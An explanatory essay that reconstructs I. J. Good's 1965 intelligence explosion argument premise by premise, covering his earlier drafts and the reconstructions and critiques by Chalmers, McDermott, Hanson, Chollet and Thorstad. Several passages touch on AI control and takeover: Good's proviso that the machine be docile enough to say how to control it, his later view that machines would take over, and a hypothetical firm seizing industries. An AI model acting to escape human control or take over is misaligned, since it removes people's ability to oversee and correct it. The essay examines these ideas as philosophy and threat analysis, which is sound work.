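# Good's 1965 intelligence explosion argument and its later premise-by-premise reconstructions

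## What did Good argue in 1965?

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the best-known version of the intelligence explosion argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one. That machine could do the same, and machine intelligence would soon rise far beyond the human level. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this rapid rise.

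Later authors have reconstructed Good's argument by rewriting that paragraph as a list of explicit premises with a conclusion, or as an equation for growth. Most later discussion starts from the reconstruction in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). He said he made the premises explicit so that opponents could see exactly which one they have to deny and what they would give up by denying it.

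### Good and his paper

Good (1916–2009) took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941, then worked at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, as the main statistician under Alan Turing, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. His work on the German Enigma cipher contributed to his later work on Bayesian inference, a statistical approach that starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Virginia Tech News' *In Memoriam* (2009) describes that work as fundamental. Good was at Oxford when the 1965 paper appeared and moved to Virginia Tech two years later.

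The paper grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of its fifty or so pages are about how a brain stores and retrieves meaning. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to activity in a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that excite one another. He added smaller groups, "subassemblies", which can be active without the person being fully conscious of it. In Good's account, the meaning of a sentence for a particular listener lies in the subassemblies that the sentence leaves active, and so in what the listener is disposed to think next.

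Good thought that brains work with meanings because meanings take less memory to store than wordings. If every proposition had a hundred possible wordings, linking two propositions by their wordings would take ten thousand links, while linking them by their meanings would take one. He expected the same saving to matter in an ultraintelligent machine, which he pictured as a very large artificial neural network, and he offered his theory of memory as a contribution to building such a machine.

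Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The explosion paragraph comes early, in a section on what such a machine would be worth, and helps explain why the neural theory that follows matters. Despite his bold opening, Good promised no blueprint and wrote that "no apology is offered for the speculative nature of the present work".

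### The paragraph in six steps

Good wrote the argument as continuous prose. Broken into lines, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".
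5. Human intelligence "would be left far behind".
6. The first such machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Line 1 is a definition, so there is nothing in it to dispute. It is a demanding one, since the machine must far surpass the best human at every intellectual activity. Line 2 is the only premise about the world, and few people would reject it. Together they imply that the machine would far surpass every human at designing machines, which is most of what Good needs for line 3. He gives no further reasons from line 4 onward, apart from a reply to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor.

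Good's six-line argument is conditional. If someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion follows. Elsewhere in the paper he made a more tentative case for the machine itself. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no calculation for the doubling. It does fit a remark later in the paper that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape, which would put most of the cost well before the human level.

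Good made his forecast in the closing section, which he introduced as mostly his own opinions. He called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make, because it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He was much more confident about the explosion itself, which he considered unquestionable if such a machine were built. The century ended without one, which counts against his timing but doesn't affect the conditional claim.

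### The versions of 1951, 1959 and 1962

The 1965 paragraph cites three of Good's earlier pieces, and the starting point differs among them. Good (1951), reviewing a book on calculating machines by the physicist D. R. Hartree in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, suggested that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". The review describes this threshold but does not mention an explosion.

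Good (1959) had already described the explosion in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at an IBM research laboratory. The lecture was mainly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end, Good supposed that people have a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and set it to work designing an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he said, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI, dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to this lecture.

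Good did not say what the 1959 machine has to be good enough for. The natural reading is that it has to be good enough to design a better machine, and in that case Good assumed in the lecture the ability he tried to derive in line 3 of the 1965 argument. The requirements for the 1959 machine are also much weaker. It could be very bad at poetry or politics, and nothing in the passage requires it to outdo the best human engineer at anything. The 1965 machine has to excel at everything, which includes designing machines.

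The later starting point makes line 3 easier to defend, because the definition already includes superhuman skill at design. But it ties the explosion to a machine that may be much harder to build than the explosion requires. If a "good enough" machine would start the explosion, it could be under way before any ultraintelligent machine existed. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be a product of the explosion, and the last invention that people needed to make would be the less capable machine that started it.

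*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), which came between the two, describes a series of increasingly expensive machines. The first has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby costs many times more, and spending a small percentage more produces "the baby Newton and better". People then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good says this will "unquestionably" lead to an explosive development in science, and a note defines "explosive" as far faster than any previous scientific development. In 1965 Good wrote instead of an explosion of intelligence, and no longer defined the term.

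Good's predicted dates also changed. In his 1959 lecture, he estimated that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. In his 1962 essay, he guessed 1978.

### The docility proviso

Good's sentence about the last invention has a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Grammatically, the condition applies only to line 6. If the machine is not docile, the explosion still happens and human intelligence still falls far behind, but the reassurance that people can stop inventing because the machine will do it for them no longer holds.

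Good's condition was that the machine would tell its builders how to control it, not that they would already know. But a machine that explains this truthfully is already cooperating on the most important point, so the condition assumes much of what it is supposed to secure. In 1959, Good had placed the responsibility on people. He said that whether the outcome was "Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

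Good acknowledged the danger in 1965 too. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value could be negative.

Many readers have seen Good's paragraph only without its condition. Chalmers ends his quotation at "need ever make", with a full stop where Good had a comma, and so does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. Others quote the condition, including the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* and Scientific American in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Leaving it out makes Good's claim unconditional. This does little harm to Chalmers's immediate purpose,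 because he is asking whether superintelligent machines will come about, which the condition does not affect, and he discusses separately whether the outcome would be good.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the writer James Barrat complains of the omission and describes a short autobiographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In the note, which he wrote in the third person, Good recalled his opening sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

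### What it takes for a conclusion to follow

Good uses "so", "then" and "thus" to claim that one thing follows from another. Logicians say that a conclusion follows from its premises when it is impossible for all the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and they call such an argument valid.

The following argument is invalid, though most people would accept it: the train leaves at nine, Anna is at the station at ten to nine, so Anna will be on the train. If Anna has come to the station to meet her sister, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. An imagined case like this is called a countermodel. It doesn't have to be likely or to be what actually happened, because it only has to show that the premises leave the conclusion open. It doesn't show that the conclusion is false, so Anna may still be on the train.

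People accept the argument about Anna because they silently add a hidden premise, an assumption that the argument needs but does not state. They may assume, for instance, that anyone who is at the station ten minutes before a train leaves will board it. Stating this premise makes the argument valid, but it also lets a critic point out that the premise is false, since people go to stations for other reasons too. Someone reconstructing Good's paragraph likewise looks for countermodels, adds premises that would rule them out, and then asks whether those premises are true.

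Good's argument also involves repetition, from each machine to the next, which follows the pattern of mathematical induction. According to Barrat, Good rediscovered induction before he was fourteen. Induction proves that a statement holds for every whole number from some starting point on. The base case shows that the statement holds for the first number, and the inductive step shows that if it holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1.

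The first n odd numbers add up to n². This is true for n = 1, since the sum is 1 = 1². Now suppose it is true for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it is also true for n + 1. Since it is true for 1, it is therefore true for 2, then for 3, and so on.

The step has to hold every time, and a long run of successes doesn't prove that it does. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

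The base case of the intelligence explosion argument is that the first ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself. The inductive step is that if any machine in the series can design a machine better than itself, the machine it designs can do the same. Chalmers, paraphrasing Good, states this step in a sentence that begins "By similar reasoning". In his own paragraph, Good gives line 3 as the base case but does not state the inductive step.

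## Which steps in Good's paragraph do not follow from what he says?

### Better than what?

In line 3, Good claims that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", but he doesn't say whether they would be better than the machines people design or better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. An explosion requires the second meaning, because machine intelligence doesn't rise if each machine can only produce its equal. Good's definition seems to support only the first, since it compares the machine only with people. Yet he meant line 3 as a deduction. In the paper's abstract, he joins it to the premise about design with "therefore".

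Chalmers closes this gap in an informal gloss on Good's paragraph. It is easiest to follow with a term for the highest level of intelligence that a system is able to give to a machine it creates, which can be called its design ability. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. People made the machine, so their design ability is at least as high as the machine's intelligence.
2. The machine is more intelligent than the people who made it.
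3. Design ability strictly rises with intelligence, so the machine's design ability is higher than theirs.
4. So the machine's design ability is higher than its own intelligence, and it can create a machine better than itself.

Step 1 is the clever part. Suppose the best human scores 100 on a made-up intelligence scale, and people build a machine that scores 200. Since people can build a machine that scores 200, anything better than they are at designing machines can build one that scores higher.

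Step 3 is an extra assumption that Good's wording doesn't quite guarantee. Suppose the machine at 200 produces designs in an afternoon that would take its makers ten years, with fewer faults and at a tenth of the cost, but none of its designs scores above 200. By most ordinary standards it far surpasses its makers at designing machines, but it still can't design anything better than itself.

A defender of Good could answer that designing the most intelligent machine possible is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine must surpass people at that too. This seems a fair reading of "all the intellectual activities". Line 3 then follows for the first ultraintelligent machine without any general law about intelligence and design, provided that people designed it. If one of the "good enough" machines of his 1959 lecture designed it instead, surpassing people at design is not enough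 to establish line 3.

### From one better machine to an endless series

So far, Good's argument covers only the base case, in which one machine can design one better machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the repetition of this step as "implicit" in Good's account.

The definition doesn't guarantee this repetition. Suppose the first machine, at 200, designs a second at 220. The second also far surpasses every human at everything, so it is ultraintelligent. But it may be no better than the first at designing machines, because its extra 20 points may come from proving theorems and composing music. Like the first machine, it could then design machines only up to 220, which is its own level. Improvement would stop after one step, even though everything Good said about ultraintelligent machines and people would still be true.

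Good's reasons for line 3 support it only for the first ultraintelligent machine, although "an ultraintelligent machine" could mean any such machine, which would imply that the second could design a better one, and so could the third. The first machine can improve on its makers' best work because its makers were people and it far surpasses people. The second machine's maker is the first machine, and the definition does not compare those two.

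The "similar reasoning" that Chalmers applies to the later machines holds only if design ability keeps rising with intelligence at every level the series reaches. If it does, the four steps above work for any machine and its maker. The second machine is more intelligent than the first, so it can create something better than the first machine's best work. Since the second machine is no better than that best work, it can create something better than itself. The same holds for every later machine, so the series never ends.

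Evidence that the assumption holds today is not evidence that it holds at every later step. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this a central complaint about arguments for an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper describes the support Chalmers offers as "local rather than global".

Thorstad gives an example of growth that looked as if it would continue: world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. People and machines multiply in very different ways, so we can't infer from this where a series of machines would stop, if it stopped at all. But anyone who had checked only the first decades would have found the feedback loop in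 population growth working.

### An endless series that stays below 243

Even if every machine designs a better one, there may be no explosion. Chalmers mentions the possibility that a 10% increase in intelligence brings only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. From any given starting level, intelligence would then rise with each generation but stay below a fixed limit, so Good's step from better machines to an explosion does not follow.

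Suppose again that the first ultraintelligent machine scores 200 and the best human scores 100. The machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, at 220, and that machine designs one that is 5% more intelligent, at 231. If the percentage gain keeps halving, the next machines score about 236.8, 239.7, 241.2 and 242.0, and the series goes on forever. Each machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none passes 243.

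Each percentage is half the one before, so the sum of 10, 5, 2.5 and the rest never reaches 20, however many machines there are. Compounding raises the total gain slightly, because each percentage applies to a larger number than the last. The total gain approaches about 21.4%, which puts the ceiling at about 242.7.

This case also satisfies the assumption that repaired the earlier steps, because design ability rises with intelligence. People at 100 can create a machine at 200, which can create one at 220, which can create one at 231. But the first machine is 100 points above the people who created it, and all its successors together add less than 43. Any explosion that follows the first machine is therefore smaller than the step from people to that machine.

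In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) objected that Chalmers's version of the argument has this problem too, because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next in line only if it beats its designer by at least a fixed amount. A long enough series therefore passes any level. If the fixed amount is 5 points, for example, getting from 200 to 1,000 takes at most 160 steps.

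Chalmers is right that his argument doesn't have the flaw McDermott describes. But because he requires each gain to meet a fixed minimum, shrinking gains raise the question of whether there will always be a next machine. In the series above, the first three gains are 20, 11 and about 5.8 points, and the fourth is about 3, so a minimum of 5 would end the series after three successors. Good's paragraph sets no minimum, so McDermott's objection applies to it directly.

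Chalmers also parodies Good's paragraph by defining a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so by Good's reasoning a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would expect this. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train a superteacher at all, and that the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink.

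He adds that a defender of Good can say machine design differs from teaching in these respects. Perhaps it does, since engineers can give a machine more hardware and teachers can't give a pupil a bigger brain, but that is a further claim about machines. The two paragraphs have the same form and nearly the same wording, so if only one is convincing, the difference must come from something Good left out.

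A series with no ceiling can also be slow. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Good didn't say in 1965 how long even one step would take.

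### One man and the community that built the machine

The gloss on line 3 treated the makers of the first machine as a single designer. Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", but building an ultraintelligent machine would probably take more than one person.

Suppose the best engineer, working alone, could design a machine that scores 50. Ten thousand engineers, using the tools and textbooks that earlier generations left them, design one that scores 200. This machine far surpasses the best engineer at everything, and working alone it can design a machine that scores 150. The machine meets Good's definition, even on the strict reading that it must create more intelligent machines than any man can. But it can't design a machine as good as itself, let alone a better one.

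*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints a 2008 online debate in which the economist Robin Hanson raised this kind of objection against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

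The team then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have made much difference, because useful tools also depend on "thousands of small insights" that usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if that is what makes UberTool implausible, anyone should expect a single machine mind to do better.

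One team that ran out of money is weak evidence. Engelbart's case also lacks the feature that matters most to Good, because the tools improved but the people using them did not become more intelligent. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer in the debate. He thought Engelbart failed where human brains succeeded partly because of a difference in how fast a system's output feeds back into the system itself. Hanson's remark about small insights is harder to dismiss, because even a very intelligent designer may need to learn many of them through use.

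François Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* opens with Good's paragraph. Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued that most human intelligence lies outside any one brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", he wrote, and a superhuman AI would be no more able than an individual human to create an AI greater than itself.

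This version is the most damaging for Good because it makes surpassing "any man" a very low bar. On Chollet's view, the cleverest person who ever lived, working alone, would make almost no progress towards an ultraintelligent machine, and something far cleverer than that person could still make almost none. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam's related point that greater-than-human intelligences are already "all around us" and advance science in ways that individuals can't.

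In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that a machine might have a far larger brain than a person, run much faster and, unlike human brains, be built for programming. He added that a machine's knowledge can be copied, while people have to teach each new generation from scratch. As evidence that one system can outdo a civilization, he cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. He also cited Garry Kasparov's chess victory over thousands of players who coordinated their moves online.

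These examples refute the general claim that one mind can never beat a large community, but they are weaker evidence about designing machines. Thousands of chess players have to agree on each move, while engineers can divide a computer into parts and work on them separately. The exact rules of Go also determine whether a program has won, but a designer may have to build and test a machine to find out whether it is any good. Yudkowsky himself guessed that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress by only a factor of 50, though he considered that more than enough to refute Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck.

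A simpler reply is that people can copy the machine. If ten thousand engineers can design a machine at 200, then ten thousand copies of a machine more intelligent than any of them should be able to design a better one. Chalmers similarly argues that hundreds of machines, each more intelligent than any human, could come close to superintelligence through speed and numbers alone.

Copying adds a premise about cost, and Good's own figures make it far from trivial. At the price he suggested for his 1959 machine, ten thousand of them would cost $1 trillion. Copying a program is cheap, but every copy needs a computer to run on. Ord gives a formula that makes the constraint clear:

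L = C × A

Here L is the total amount of AI labour, C is the computing power available for it, and A is how efficiently the AI uses that power. If the first ultraintelligent machine needs all the computing power its owners have, they can't run a second copy at full speed until C or A increases. The copies would also have to work well together. The growth models that Ord discusses assume that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Identical copies might duplicate even more work, since they would tend to have the same ideas.

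A weaker form of line 3 can also hold without any copying. The new machine can join the community that built it, and the enlarged community can presumably design something better than the old one could. Chollet accepts roughly this. He expects people to go on using AI to build better AI, though Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects the gains to be linear. Good would then have a series of better machines but no reason to expect an explosion, because one machine may add very little to what thousands of people are already doing.

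### "Could", "would" and "left far behind"

Good moves from what a machine could do in line 3 to what would happen in line 4, which assumes that the machines use their ability. A machine that could design a better one may never do so because its owners want it to look for new drugs, or it may produce a design that nobody pays to build. Chalmers states the missing condition as "If every machine in turn does what it is capable of". His numbered version makes an exception for "defeaters", his word for whatever stops a system from using its ability to create more intelligent systems.

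Good then says that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind", as if this would result from the explosion. But an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human by definition, so human intelligence is far behind as soon as the first one exists. This is true even without an explosion, for example if the machine can't design its own equal or its successors never get past some fixed level, so it doesn't support the claim that there will be an explosion. Good may have meant that the gap would keep growing. That isn't true by definition, but it only repeats the claim that there will be an explosion.

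The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021), in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, compares Good's paragraph to the ontological argument for the existence of God, which critics say defines God into existence. The comparison is a little unfair to the paragraph as a whole, because Good doesn't infer from his definition that anyone will build the machine. It fits the words "left far behind" better, because there Good presents part of his definition as a consequence of the explosion.

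Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, although he gave the explosion as his reason for it. Even if the machine never designed a better one, it would still surpass every human inventor. With enough affordable copies of it, people could stop inventing.

### The missing premises

To get from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion, Good's paragraph needs at least these additions:

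- A machine that far surpasses people at designing machines can create more intelligent machines than they can, and doesn't just design faster or more cheaply.
- Design ability keeps rising with intelligence at every level that the series reaches.
- The gains don't shrink so quickly that they add up to only a small increase.
- Each step takes little enough time for the whole rise to be rapid.
- The machine, or as many copies of it as people can afford to run, can outdo the whole community that built it, and not just each of its members.
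- The machines use their ability to design better machines, and someone builds what they design.

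## How did Chalmers rebuild the argument premise by premise?

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument about three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

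1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+, absent defeaters.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls line 1 the equivalence premise, line 2 the extension premise and line 3 the amplification premise. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects line 4 has to reject one of the others.

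The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but not everyone uses the terms the same way. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) keeps his labels but applies "super-intelligence" to AI+, while Chalmers applies it to AI++.

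"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the periods in the three premises, which Chalmers also treats as centuries, with perhaps one more century added. He deliberately chose long periods. He thought "soon after" could reasonably mean "within years", and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but the argument doesn't depend on either estimate.

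The time limits keep the conclusion from being trivial. Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because intelligence is already rising and will eventually reach the level of AI++. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and cultural development adds to this. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

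Chalmers limited defeaters to things that stop a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. If anything that prevents AI++ counted as a defeater, line 4 would mean little more than that AI++ will come unless something prevents it. A nuclear war that wrecks the computer industry is a defeater, but if the laws of physics ruled out AI++, one of the premises would be false instead.

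### From people to AI+

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that people could emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. He says the human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate this machine before long. An emulated brain would be AI. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

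Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone here, so a critic who thinks that an emulated brain would lack consciousness or real understanding can still accept the conclusion. To resist it, a critic has to deny that the brain is a machine or that people will emulate it within centuries. In 2012, Chalmers offered what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates" of how long emulation would take. He thought people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and one more for its body and surroundings. AI would then arrive by about 2300, which still counts as "before long".

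The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people can't design something more intelligent than themselves without complete knowledge of their own minds. Chalmers replied that copying a brain by brute force needs little theory, and that researchers could work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy.

His other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. By 2012, Chalmers preferred to give this argument a secondary role. One reason was that people may be unable to reproduce anything as complex as hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Another was a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had discussed in their commentary. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it was for evolution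 to produce must live on such a planet, so its evolution here doesn't show that it was easy. Demoting the argument does little damage to his case, because one sound argument for the premise is enough.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods of creating AI, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably all qualify. If a learning algorithm produces AI, for example, people will probably soon find a better algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since parents have no easy way to make it produce more intelligent children.

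Chalmers argues for the extension premise by claiming that AI will come from an extendible method, that people will soon be able to extend this method, and that extending it will yield AI+. He says only the first claim is open to question, because the other two follow from the definition of an extendible method.

Chalmers's premise that an extendible method for producing AI will lead to AI+ doesn't quite hold, because AI only has to match an average human, while AI+ has to beat the best one. Suppose an average human scores 60 on a made-up scale and the best human scores 100. If a method produces machines at 60, and people can easily improve it until it produces machines at 75 but no further, then the method is extendible and produces AI, but never AI+. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough for this premise, but that amount has to cover the distance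 from the average human to the best, and nothing in the definition guarantees that it will. He could repair the argument by requiring a method that people can extend past the best human, but then the claim that AI will come from such a method needs more support. His support is that it would be odd if human intelligence happened to lie just at a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can create.

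Brain emulation also fits the extension premise badly. Beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately only gives a better copy of the same brain. So Chalmers's main argument for AI relies on a method that he doesn't consider clearly extendible. He answers that emulation would help people find a method that is. They could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and use them to learn how thinking works. In his formal premise, the method that produces AI is itself extendible, and the commentator Prinz (2013) summarises it that way. Chalmers's defence supports only the weaker claim that the method will be extendible or will soon lead to one that is, but that is enough for his argument.

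Several critics have thought that extendible methods drive the explosion. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) answers objections from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who thought that arguments for a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. His example was Chalmers's remark about improving the learning algorithm, but that remark belongs to the extension premise, where people make the improvement. Walsh's distinction matters for the amplification premise, where machines have to make it.

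Muehlhauser (2012) summarised Chalmers as suggesting that AI will lead to an intelligence explosion if it comes from an extendible method. McDermott objected to Chalmers that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that extendibility plays no role in the step from AI+ to AI++. He doubts that any single method would get that far, and expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

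### From AI+ to AI++ by induction

Chalmers describes his case for the amplification premise as essentially Good's argument. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (the Greek letter delta), and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. After AI₁, each AIₙ₊₁ is a machine that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument then has three steps:

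1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, from AI₁ onwards, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

It follows that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters. Step 2 is the inductive step that Good did not state, and Chalmers derives it from three claims:

- AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, and AIₙ is the more intelligent of the two. This is true by definition.
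- Absent defeaters, AIₙ will use its capacity to create intelligent systems. This is also true by definition, because anything that stops it counts as a defeater.
- If AIₙ is ahead of AIₙ₋₁ by at least δ, then the best machine that AIₙ can create is ahead of the best that AIₙ₋₁ can create by at least δ. This is a substantive claim, and it could be false. Chalmers calls it a proportionality thesis.

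Suppose people with an intelligence of 100 create AI₁ at 110, so δ is 10 points. AI₁ is 10 points ahead of people, so the best machine it can create must be at least 10 points ahead of the best machine they can create. People have created a machine at 110, so AI₁ can create one at 120 or higher. Absent defeaters, it will create one, and this machine is AI₂. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can create a machine at 130, which can create one at 140, and so on.

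Chalmers says step 1 is true by definition. That holds if the creator is one person or a machine below AI+, since AI+ is more intelligent than any human. But if AI₀ is a research community that is collectively more intelligent than any of its members, the first AI+ might be no more intelligent than its creator, which would leave no positive δ to start the series.

Step 3 depends on how intelligence is measured. A critic could say that any number of gains of δ might never add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. To rule this out, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Using ratios makes AI++ much harder to reach. If a mouse scores 1 and the best human 100, a machine that exceeds the human by the same number of points as the human exceeds the mouse scores 199, while one that exceeds the human by the same ratio scores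 10,000. Starting from 100, gains of 10 points per machine take AI₁₀ to 200, just past the first threshold, but gains of 10% take it to only about 259, far short of the second.

Chalmers can restrict the substantive claim to one type of machine, as long as people can create an AI+ of that type and each such machine can create the next. He can also restrict it to a single value of δ and a limited number of steps, and suggests 100 steps as an example. For intelligence to rise a hundredfold in 100 steps, each machine would have to be about 4.7% more intelligent than its creator.

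The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that the series can't reach AI++ because a machine with the powers of an ordinary computer can never create one that computes things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that AI++ doesn't need such powers. If people have only the powers of an ordinary computer, then mice, apes and Einstein all fall within that range, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of it.

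Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis. He called it the key issue and thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. He also said he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

### The proof with G and G′

Chalmers also gave a more exact version, which covers abilities other than general intelligence. Let G be a function that assigns a positive number to every thinking system, such as its level of intelligence or programming ability. He then defines another function, G′ (read "G prime"):

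G′(x) = the highest level of G that x is able to give to a system it creates

If G measures intelligence, G′ is design ability. G "strictly tracks" G′ if, whenever system a has a higher G than system b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Under the proportionality thesis, a system that is 10% more intelligent has at least 10% more design ability. The series that starts at 200, 220 and 231 and stays below 243 violates the thesis, because the machine at 220 is 10% more intelligent than the machine at 200 but has only 5% more design ability.

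Chalmers calls G "self-amplifying" relative to people if it meets two conditions:

- People can create a system above their own level, so G′(people) > G(people).
- G strictly tracks G′ in all systems "downstream" from people, meaning those that people reach through a series of creations in which G rises every time.

He then proves that G will grow without limit, absent defeaters:

1. Let AI₀ be people. They can create a system AI₁ with a higher G. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
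2. Since G strictly tracks G′, G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
3. People can create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁).
4. So G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁), which means that AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own level of G.
5. By the same reasoning, every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ with at least δ times its own level of G.

Chalmers doesn't write out line 3, but the proof needs it, just as Good's claim about "even better machines" did.

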